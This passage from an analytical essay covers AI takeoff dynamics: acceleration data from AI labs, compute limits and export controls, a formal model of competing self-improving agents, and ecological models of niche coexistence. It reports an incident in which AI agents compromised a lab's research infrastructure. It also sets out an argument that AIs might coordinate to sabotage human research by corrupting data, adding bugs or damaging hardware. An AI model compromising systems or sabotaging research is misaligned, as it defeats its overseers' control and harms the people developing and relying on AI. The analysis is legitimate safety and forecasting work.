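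More recent data from OpenAI suggests that AI is quickly becoming more capable at AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's internal use of coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Working without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

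These figures are evidence about closure as well as skill. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed at least one human intervention. If people have to check or rescue most of the longer tasks, a smarter model won't speed up research by as much as its ability would suggest. To estimate the reproduction number R, researchers would need to know more than the success rate. They would have to know how much the agents speed up the arrival of the next model, and how much harder the remaining research has become. Measurement may be getting more difficult too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant capabilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

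Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one of them. If the steps use equal resources at first, making one of them a hundred times more efficient less than doubles overall efficiency. AI could also reach the limit of possible improvement on a particular task. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Labs could therefore have several growth spurts at different times, with the lead changing hands as each spurt ends.

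### Which limits are private?

The laws of physics and the time that experiments take limit all developers. Running out of ideas is mostly a shared limit too, since labs use similar methods and read the same papers. But a lab that discovers a new paradigm and keeps it secret has a higher limit than the others until the secret gets out. Data limits can be shared or specific to one developer. All the major developers can train on the public web, while a company's records of how customers use its products belong to that company alone.

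Computing power is the clearest private limit. Huawei, China's leading AI chip developer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. The research group Epoch AI, which published their analysis, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028, in its data centre database (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

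The national comparison looks similar. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance, and find that Huawei's total is about 4% of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because US export controls restrict the technology it needs.

China has the advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge investment in power generation could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The US may therefore struggle to power its chips, while China doesn't have enough good chips to use with its power. For now, the chip shortage looks like the tighter limit, since Horinger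 is far behind Colossus 2 despite the abundant energy.

Chinese companies can partly get around the shortage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites estimates that remote access to foreign data centres gives China the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is 12 times Horinger's capacity this year.

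A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or only about 760 H100s. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites that operate as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements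 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

Wealth is another private limit, and automation may make it more important. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If a lab can't afford to run enough agents, less of each improvement feeds back into its research, which lowers R as well as slowing the research. Burtsev's basic model includes only money's effect on speed.

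### Which private limits only cause delay?

If two developers' computing power grows at the same rate, the one with less stays a fixed length of time behind the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a site with 7% of another's capacity is 2.2 years behind. Horinger's capacity is projected to grow much more slowly, by about 75% in a little over a year, so its lag behind Colossus 2 will lengthen if Colossus 2 keeps pace with the world as a whole.

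Burtsev's model can also be used to estimate how long a shortage of computing power would delay a lab. He assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that available capacity grows by about a quarter each year. In the weak runaway scenario, a lab with eight times the capacity it needs for AGI never runs short on the way to ASI. A lab with twice the capacity it needs runs short and reaches ASI about four years later. The labs have the same algorithms and R, so the difference is entirely due to infrastructure.

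A shortage of chips could instead cause a plateau if better algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than a lab has. A lab with a fixed number of chips would then stop improving, even if it had access to every new discovery. A study they cite offers some evidence for a milder version. It found that training algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. The difference may be partly because developers were building ever larger models and designed their algorithms for that scale. With fewer chips, they might find algorithms that suit smaller scales.

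Huawei's position shows how one shortage can replace another. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia and Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production increases. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produces in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A forecast based on memory alone would greatly underestimate how long Huawei will remain limited.

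Legal limits are the easiest to reverse. In January 2026, ten months before the remote-access rule, the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for strict controls, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A single US decision could therefore move China's limit by two or three years in either direction.

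Most of the known private limits look like delays. Chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, but nothing in principle prevents a country from building them, and governments can repeal laws. The harm from a delay depends on how fast the leader is moving. A two-year lag would matter little if the step from AGI to ASI took decades, but in Burtsev's rapid transition it is more than four times as long as the whole step. A temporary limit can then have a permanent effect, because the leader may have time to stop the follower from ever catching up.

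### Limits that developers or AIs choose

A developer can also slow its own progress. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, some training resumed under tighter security, but for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Two weeks is short compared with a lead of several months. A longer pause would use up more of that lead, so a company that fears losing it has a strong reason to keep its pauses short.

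The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs might choose to stop improving themselves. A more capable successor could threaten the AI that made it, for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten humans. The successor might have different goals and treat its maker as an obstacle. Salib sees this risk as a reason for an AI not to self-improve, even if, as is usually thought, greater ability would help it achieve almost any goal.

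An AI can't avoid this risk just by giving its successor the same training objective, because systems often learn goals that were only correlated with success during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI's successor could go wrong in the same way, and the AI couldn't reliably check, because nobody knows how to read a system's goals from its billions of parameters. Even exact copies could become rivals if each one's goal is about what it achieves itself.

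The outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning its successors with its own goals. Salib thinks AIs will most likely gain them in that order, because recognising the risk is easiest and alignment is hardest. In that case, an AI would decline to improve itself once it reached roughly human level, and progress would plateau until someone solved alignment. If AIs learned to align their successors first, they would have no reason to stop.

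Experience since 2024 casts some doubt on Salib's argument. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, but OpenAI's agents now complete many of the research tasks involved in building their successors. This shows that an AI's ability to describe the risk is not enough to make it stop. It doesn't refute his argument, which applies to AIs that pursue their own goals and can influence the decision. But as long as humans decide which models to train, an AI's preference for a plateau may have little effect.

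Restraint also limits only the AIs that exercise it. If nine AIs stop improving themselves and a tenth continues, the tenth pulls ahead. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than humans do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware, so that nobody could build a more capable rival. But a group of AIs that could reliably stop everyone else from advancing would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if none of its members had improved itself.

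## A formal model of racing AI agents with unequal limits

Nathan Langley's working paper *The Singleton Attractor* (May 2026) asks whether self-improving agents can coexist if some face limits that others don't. Langley concludes that a stable oligopoly, with several agents staying powerful, requires one agent to be structurally unable to reach increasing returns, meaning growth faster than exponential. The model's equations imply the opposite. Two agents coexist most easily when they have the same limits, and if only one can reach increasing returns, it usually leaves the other behind permanently.

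In this model, a "limited" agent is one that can't reach runaway growth. It still improves forever without plateauing, but at a slowing rate.

### The model's assumptions

Langley described the project earlier in a post under the username ninjahawk. According to ninjahawk's *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, the ingredients are old and the combination is new. The growth law comes from Yudkowsky. The competition for resources comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to acquire resources. The model amounts to five assumptions:

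| Assumption | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A single number measures each agent's capability, and the agents start unequal | S₁ > S₂ > 0 |
| An agent with all the resources it can use follows the usual growth law | dS/dt = S^(1 − β) |
| Returns switch from diminishing to increasing at a threshold T, which a limited agent can never make use of | β > 0 below T, β < 0 above T |
| Agents divide a fixed pool of resources according to their capability | rᵢ = Sᵢ^α / (S₁^α + S₂^α + …) |
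| An agent's speed of growth is proportional to its share of the pool | dSᵢ/dt = rᵢSᵢ^(1 − β) |

The new parameter is α, the resource-capture exponent. If α is 1, an agent twice as capable as its rival gets twice as many resources. If α is 2, it gets four times as many, and if α is 0, both get the same amount.

### When a lead widens

Langley's Theorem 3.2 says that a lead widens when α is greater than β. To see why, divide an agent's speed of growth by its capability, which gives its growth rate:

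growth rate of agent i = Sᵢ^(α − β) / (S₁^α + S₂^α)

The fraction has the same denominator for both agents, so the agent with the larger numerator grows faster. If α is greater than β, the numerator increases with capability, so the leader grows faster and the ratio of its capability to the follower's rises. If α equals β, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If α is less than β, the follower grows faster. The leader has more resources but works on harder problems, and the sign of α − β determines which effect is stronger.

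The theorem therefore also gives a condition for coexistence. Suppose β is 0.5 for both agents, neither ever reaches the threshold, and the leader starts twice as capable as the follower.

| α | Leader ÷ follower when the follower has grown 10-fold | When it has grown 100-fold | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 98 | Infinite, because the follower stalls after growing 264-fold |

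In the first row, the ratio tends to 1 and the agents coexist with identical limits, so coexistence doesn't require unequal limits. In the last row, a singleton forms although neither agent has runaway growth. The follower's share of resources shrinks so quickly that its capability never exceeds 264 times its starting level.

Giving the agents different limits makes coexistence harder. Suppose both start at a capability of 1 and α is 0.3, but β is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. The first agent is 2.4 times as capable as the second when the second reaches 100, and 15 times as capable when the second reaches 10,000. The ratio keeps growing, even though α is below both values of β and neither agent has increasing returns.

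Nobody knows what α is for AI companies. Investors give more money to labs with better models, which raises α. But US export controls allocate chips by nationality, so a Chinese lab with an excellent model can't get a proportionate share of the world's best chips.

### When only one agent can reach runaway growth

Theorem 3.4 covers the case at the centre of Langley's claim, in which one agent passes the threshold for increasing returns and the other never can. As long as the first agent keeps at least a fixed share of the resources, its capability becomes infinite in finite time. The limited agent has diminishing returns, so its capability is still finite at that point, and the ratio of the first agent's capability to the second's becomes infinite.

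This contradicts the claim about oligopoly. ninjahawk says coexistence requires "structurally different growth ceilings", meaning that one agent can never reach a negative β. Theorem 3.4 assumes exactly that difference and derives a singleton from it.

The project's simulations support the same conclusion. In one comparison, the ratio between two agents' capabilities was 1.55 at t = 6.8 when neither had increasing returns. With the same starting capabilities but one agent past the threshold, with a β of −0.3, the ratio at that time was about 19 million. A β of −0.3 means that the growth rate doubles each time capability rises tenfold, which isn't extreme.

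The correct condition is that *neither* agent can reach increasing returns, which requires a limit on both. In that case, Theorem 3.4 doesn't apply, and the agents can coexist if α is below their common β.

### How a limited agent can still win

The unlimited agent generally wins, but if the limited agent starts far enough ahead, it can take so many resources that the unlimited agent never benefits from increasing returns.

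The equations can be solved exactly because the total in the denominator of the resource formula slows every agent by the same factor, which only changes how fast a shared clock runs. Measured on that clock, each agent's capability S grows at a rate proportional to S^(1 − β + α), whatever its rivals do. If α is greater than β, an agent's capability goes to infinity at a finite time on the clock, and the agent with the earliest such time wins. As it approaches that time, it absorbs nearly all the resources, so the clock almost stops and the other agents stall.

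Suppose α is 1 and both agents start with a β of 0.5. The unlimited agent starts at a capability of 1, and its β drops to −0.3 when its capability reaches 4.5. Its capability would go to infinity at time 1.17. The capability of a limited agent that starts at S₀ would go to infinity at time 2/√S₀, which is before the unlimited agent's if S₀ is more than about 2.9.

| Limited agent's starting lead | Outcome |
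|---|---|
| 2 times | The unlimited agent goes to infinity when the limited agent has reached 65 |
| 3 times | The unlimited agent passes the threshold but stalls at about 26 |
| 4 times | The unlimited agent stalls at 4, just short of the threshold |

In the second row, the losing agent reaches increasing returns but still loses, because its resources shrink faster than its returns improve. In the last two rows, the limited agent becomes the singleton despite growing slowly. The lead it needs depends on how far the unlimited agent is from the threshold for increasing returns. If the threshold is 10, a lead of slightly more than twofold is enough to starve the unlimited agent of resources, but if the threshold is 2, the limited agent has to start about five times as capable.

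So the agent with the better long-run prospects can lose, but the contest still ends with one winner rather than an oligopoly. Unequal limits affect which agent wins, and a lead near the critical value only prolongs the contest.

### Plateaus would change the result

The unlimited agent's victory in Theorem 3.4 requires its capability to grow without limit, and starvation requires the same of the leader's capability. Neither can happen if the leader's capability plateaus.

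Suppose the leader stops improving at 100 while the follower is at 2. If α is 1, the follower still gets about 2% of the resources, so it grows roughly fifty times slower than it would with all of them. But its share no longer shrinks, so it keeps improving until it reaches its own plateau. The final ratio is then the ratio of the two ceilings, as it was for systems that don't compete. Because every runaway phase ends in Burtsev's model, it gives more reason to expect coexistence than Langley's does, although a follower that needs fifty times as long may not survive long enough to reach its plateau.

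The model also uses a single number for capability, so it can't represent an agent that is better at research but worse at raising money, or ahead in mathematics but behind in robotics. Its results also depend on the units used to measure capability. In the example above, the unlimited agent's speed more than triples the instant it crosses the threshold, because S^1.3 is much larger than S^0.5 when S is 4.5. If the threshold were at a capability below 1, the same switch would slow the agent down. A researcher can avoid the jump by adding a constant to the growth law.

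### More than two agents

Langley proves the theorems for two agents and leaves the case of many agents as a conjecture. In the simulations, ten agents with unequal starting capabilities competed in 200 trials, and the initial leader won every time. Agents always dropped out in order of capability, weakest first.

These results were almost inevitable. If all the agents have the same growth law and share one pool of resources, they follow the same path on the shared clock from different starting points, so none can overtake another. The clock argument also proves the case of many agents, provided they all compete for the same resources and there are no random shocks. If at least one agent would go to infinity on the clock, the one that would do so at the earliest reading wins and the rest stall, unless two agents tie exactly. The proof doesn't cover agents with partly separate resources, which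 are more realistic.

ninjahawk also fitted a formula to the time that a leader needs to become ten times as capable as its rivals. The time rises almost in proportion to the number of agents (N^0.96) and falls only slightly with a larger head start (gap^−0.15), so doubling the initial gap saves about 10%. It would be a mistake to conclude that adding AI labs to the race delays a singleton in the same way. In the simulations, twenty agents have to share what ten agents had before, so each gets about half as much and grows half as fast. A new AI lab usually brings money and chips of its own.

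The model also has no natural unit of time. To apply it to competing civilisations in space, ninjahawk sets one unit to ten million years and calculates that a singleton would emerge about 23 million years after the threshold. For AI labs, a unit could be a week or a decade, and the equations give no basis for choosing between them. The choice determines whether a follower has time to respond.

### Agents with separate resources

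Competition for resources drives much of this. ninjahawk varied how much two agents' resources overlapped, from completely to not at all, and recorded the average ratio of their capabilities at t = 15.

| Overlap | Average ratio at t = 15 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 265,477 |
| 0.5 | 85,290 |
| 0.2 | 15,357 |
| 0.1 | 3,612 |
| 0 | 1,103 |

Langley treats the last row as the main discovery because the agents separate by a factor of over a thousand even though they don't compete. This result is the basis for the claim that separate niches aren't enough for coexistence and that only different growth ceilings are.

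But both agents in this experiment can pass the threshold, and with no overlap, the follower also goes to infinity, a fixed time after the leader. The ratio at t = 15 therefore depends mainly on how close the leader was to its own divergence when the simulation stopped. If β is −0.3, a ratio of 1,103 means that the leader was about a seventh of the follower's lag away from diverging. The ratio would have been about 8 one full lag before t = 15, and in the millions moments after it. The published figures are averages over several runs, so this calculation describes a typical run at best.

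The first and last rows also describe different situations. With full overlap, the follower never catches up because the leader deprives it of resources. With no overlap, the follower is only delayed, and the model doesn't include attacks that could destroy it in the meantime.

Langley presents the result as a correction to earlier work. Bostrom's 2005 paper doesn't argue that agents could coexist by occupying separate niches, though ninjahawk names it among the places where that idea appears. Bostrom comes closest when he says that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. Agents in separate niches on the same planet can affect one another, so his remark doesn't imply that they could coexist.

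### Luck and newcomers

A small random advantage might let a weaker agent win, so Langley added noise to the growth of two agents, one of which started with a 10% lead. There were 300 trials at each noise level. With almost no noise, the initial leader always won. At the highest level, it won 47% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. ninjahawk reported that a singleton formed in every trial, and concluded that noise affects which agent wins but doesn't prevent a singleton from forming.

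Langley's working paper rightly withdraws this claim. In a model where capabilities go to infinity, one of any two agents will reach infinity first, and at that moment the ratio between their capabilities is infinite. Even two identical agents with slightly different luck would count as a singleton and a loser. Because practically every pair of agents would pass this test, we can learn little about noise from it.

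The simulations of newcomers are more informative about the period before the threshold, when the race is still undecided and newcomers can take it over. New agents arrived at random times with random capabilities, and most were weak. When one arrived every hundred time units on average, the incumbent survived in 99% of trials. With one arrival per unit, it survived in 48%, and with about six per unit, it never did.

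After an incumbent passes the threshold, the capability that a newcomer needs to displace it rises rapidly. At the crossing, three times the incumbent's original capability is enough. The requirement rises to 19 times about one time unit later, and to 2,356 times after two units. These numbers apply to a newcomer that has the same growth law and has to bring its own capability. A newcomer that could copy the incumbent's discoveries would need much less.

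### Why pooling resources fails in the model

In the essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects agents to form coalitions against any emerging hegemon, as states have often done, and gives this as one reason to expect a multipolar world.

Langley tested this idea with eight agents that formed a coalition against one slightly stronger agent. Together they received 88% of the resources, but each member got only about 11%, while the outsider got 12%. The outsider reached the threshold first and won, even though no member betrayed the coalition or had any reason to leave it.

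The resource formula gives these percentages if α is 1, each coalition member has a capability of 1.0, and the outsider has 1.1. The coalition didn't help its members because, when α is 1, agents that pool their capability and divide the proceeds equally get exactly what they would have got separately. This result therefore doesn't show that coalitions are futile.

| α | Each member's share | Outsider's share |
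|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| 1.2 | 11.4% | 8.5% |

With an α of 1.2, every coalition member gets more than the outsider and can catch up with it, but with an α of 0.8, pooling hurts the coalition because the formula then favours small competitors. Nobody has measured α, and a small change in it can reverse the result.

Langley also compared three kinds of behaviour in 50 trials each: no cooperation, cooperation whenever it was advantageous, and perfect cooperation by everyone against whichever agent was ahead. A singleton formed in every trial, and the average time until one agent was ten times as capable as the others was 10.09 units in all three cases. Cooperation probably again made no difference to anyone's resources. ninjahawk instead interprets the result to mean that cooperation holds back one leader after another until some agent breaks away, but that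 process would be unlikely to take as long, to two decimal places, as a race with no opposition to the leader.

A coalition could also divide its resources unequally. If the eight members gave all 88% to one of them, that agent would quickly overtake the outsider. Langley accepts that a full merger would work, but notes that the merged agent would be the new singleton. This is true, though the members would care a great deal about who controlled it. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can be a federation of many independent parties, and a joint project with shared control could be such a federation. The coalitions that Millidge has in mind might also threaten or sabotage a leader instead of outgrowing it, which Langley's equations don't include.

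### Is AI progress faster than exponential?

Theorem 3.4 matters in practice only if some AI developer can reach a negative β. Langley fitted the model to six measures of AI progress and found no statistically significant acceleration in any of them. This is weak evidence against increasing returns, because a fairly large change in speed can go undetected in a handful of noisy data points. It is also out of date, and researchers have since published more data, including figures from inside a leading lab.

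Some evidence points to a slowdown. In 2025, the AI evaluation group METR reported that the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take human experts, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and put the inflection point, after which growth would slow, at 6 June 2025. Their second model used separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning (working through a problem in steps before answering). They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Progress would then need another breakthrough to continue at the old pace.

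The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of task length, while Ge and colleagues measured errors in task length itself, which gives most of the weight to the few most recent models. They acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than replace them with their own.

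Later data doesn't show the slowdown. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 15 points in the year after June 2025, about the same pace as in the previous nine months. Test scores can also follow an S-curve simply because models have few questions left to get wrong. METR (2026) added harder tasks to its collection in January, but the new version still has relatively few that the latest models can't do.

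Other evidence points to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves by how well they predicted later results. One curve goes to infinity at a definite date, as in Langley's model. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Those three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the second two to three times as steep. Several curves with continuing acceleration did nearly as well, so the data can't rule them out.

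The difference between these curves matters for the theory because increasing returns would require progress to keep speeding up as capability rises. Two straight lines describe a one-off improvement in method, followed by steady, faster progress. As of August 2026, Epoch AI still described the best models since September 2024 as following a single line, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

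### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence for continuing acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

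METR tentatively estimates that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

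Epoch's public scores allow a rough check of the speed-up. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. By late July, Anthropic had released another major model that didn't beat Fable 5's score, and measuring to that date instead lowers the rate to about 19 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain by around three points either way, so these comparisons are imprecise, but they are consistent with METR's estimate that progress sped up.

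In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much the labour of Anthropic's researchers must speed up for AI capability to advance twice as fast. Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, up from the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used.

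This argument matters for β because ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. If the help stops growing, progress slows again. If it grows faster than the difficulty, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and emphasises that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

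One doubling of the growth rate isn't enough to determine β, even if METR's estimate is exactly right. If AI caused the whole speed-up and the growth rate doubled while capability rose tenfold, β would be −0.3, the value in Langley's simulations. If capability instead rose a hundredfold, β would be −0.15. Nobody knows how many times more capable a model becomes when it gains 15 points on an index, so the same data fits both values.

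For rival developers, it matters more whether only one of them is accelerating. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Neither would mean that Anthropic has a kind of growth its rivals lack. So far, Anthropic's acceleration has also mostly closed a gap with OpenAI. Its best model was 3.4 points below OpenAI's on Epoch's index in October 2025, and Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead in June 2026, which is well within the margin of error.

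## Niches that let a less capable system survive

Langley's claim that separate niches can't help a weaker agent survive came from a model in which capability grows without limit. If every system has a ceiling, a niche can determine whether a weaker system survives. A niche is a set of tasks or resources that a system depends on and that others only partly compete for. Ecologists have studied for about a century how different two competitors must be to coexist, and their equations show how large a disadvantage a niche can offset.

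### Competition for a single resource

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes with a regular supply of food. Two species each thrived alone, but when he grew them together, one died out. The losing species survived alongside a third, which fed in a different part of the tube. Ecologists concluded from such experiments that two species depending on exactly the same resource can't coexist indefinitely, which they call the competitive exclusion principle.

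The same reasoning applies to prices. Suppose two AI companies sell the same service to the same customers, and one breaks even at $2 per task and the other at $3. The cheaper company can expand until the price is close to $2, and then its rival loses money on every sale. The rival might have the more capable AI, but that doesn't help it if customers have no use for the extra ability.

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, give the general rule that at most M species can stably coexist on M resources. Each surviving species must have a growth rate of zero at the same resource levels, and M levels can normally satisfy only M such conditions. The rule limits only the number of survivors, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular weak species will be one of them.

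### When a weaker competitor survives

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations answer that for two competitors:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N is the size of each competitor, which for an AI system could be the amount of computing power it can pay to run on. As in logistic growth, K is the size it would reach alone and r is how fast it grows when small. The overlap coefficient a₂₁ is the harm that one unit of system 1 does to system 2, relative to the harm that system 2 does to itself by growing one unit. A capability limit restricts a system's ability rather than its size, but it also lowers K if a less capable system attracts less money.

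Both systems survive if each can grow from almost nothing while the other is at full size. When system 1 is at K₁ and system 2 is tiny, system 2 grows at a rate of r₂(1 − a₂₁K₁/K₂), which is positive only if a₂₁ is below K₂/K₁. By the same argument, system 1 can recover from near zero only if a₁₂ is below K₁/K₂.

If K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 50, the stronger system survives as long as a₁₂ is below 2, but the weaker one survives only if a₂₁ is below 0.5. The table gives the final sizes when a₁₂ and a₂₁ are equal.

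| Overlap | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.4, the stronger system takes up 40 of the 50 units that the weaker one could fill, so the weaker one survives. At 0.6 it would take up 60, and the weaker one disappears. The weaker system needs a more isolated niche when the gap between the ceilings is bigger. If the stronger system's ceiling is ten times higher, the overlap has to be below 0.1 for the weaker one to survive. If the stronger system could grow without limit at a constant overlap, the weaker one would eventually disappear at any overlap above zero.

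But the overlap might not stay constant as the leader grows. The follower is threatened when the leader grows inside its niche, but loses nothing more when the leader moves into areas the follower never used. If the leader's ceiling rises from 100 to 1,000 by moving into such areas, it still takes up only 40 units of the follower's niche, and a₂₁ falls from 0.4 to 0.04.

The growth rate, r, doesn't appear in either condition. If the weaker system grew ten times as fast, it would recover ten times as fast at an overlap of 0.4, but it would still end up at 12. At 0.6 it would die out faster, because r also multiplies the decline. These results hold only if K stays fixed. Cui and colleagues write the equations in a form where K equals r divided by the strength of self-crowding, so a species that grows faster with the same crowding also has a higher K. For an AI company, faster growth might well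 attract investment that raises K.

A head start matters when neither system can grow while it is rare. With the same ceilings, suppose a₂₁ is 0.6 and a₁₂ is 2.5, perhaps because the weaker system's customers would find it very expensive to switch. The system established first then keeps the other out, even if the first is weaker.

### Chesson's condition

The ecologist Peter Chesson put these conditions into a more general form, which separates how much two competitors overlap from how unequal they are:

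ρ < κ < 1/ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the niche overlap, √(a₁₂a₂₁), and κ (kappa) is the ratio of their competitive abilities, (K₁/K₂)√(a₂₁/a₁₂). If the overlap is the same in both directions, ρ is that overlap and κ is K₁/K₂. An overlap of 0.4 allows any ratio between 0.4 and 2.5, which includes the ratio of 2 in the example. An overlap of 0.6 allows only ratios between 0.6 and 1.67.

The less equal the competitors are, the more distinct their niches have to be. Even equally capable competitors need some difference in niche to coexist stably, because at an overlap of 1 the permitted range has no width. If two equally capable AI systems had identical customers and suppliers, nothing would pull them back into balance after one got slightly ahead.

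Ecologists can test this by planting one species in an established stand of another. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes such an experiment, in which the native plant could spread through stands of the introduced one in both wet and dry soil. The closest equivalent for AI would be testing whether a new developer can grow in a market that a stronger one already serves.

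Cui and colleagues point out that even in biology the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a species that can't grow from very low numbers may still succeed if many arrive at once. An AI lab that needs a billion-dollar data centre before it can sell anything could be in this position. The overlap and the abilities can also depend on which other competitors are present. *Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation* finds that, in a model with five species and two resources, making one species fitter can end the coexistence of two others. A stable division of the market between a weaker AI system and one rival might therefore end when a third system improves.

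Chance can also affect whether the less capable system survives. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) studies how random births and deaths can eliminate a species that would survive according to the equations, and how this depends on niche overlap. A system that settles at 12 units beside a rival with 95 has little to spare if it loses a large customer or an investor.

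### What could be a niche for an AI system?

| Possible niche | What keeps a stronger rival out | What could let it in |
|---|---|---|
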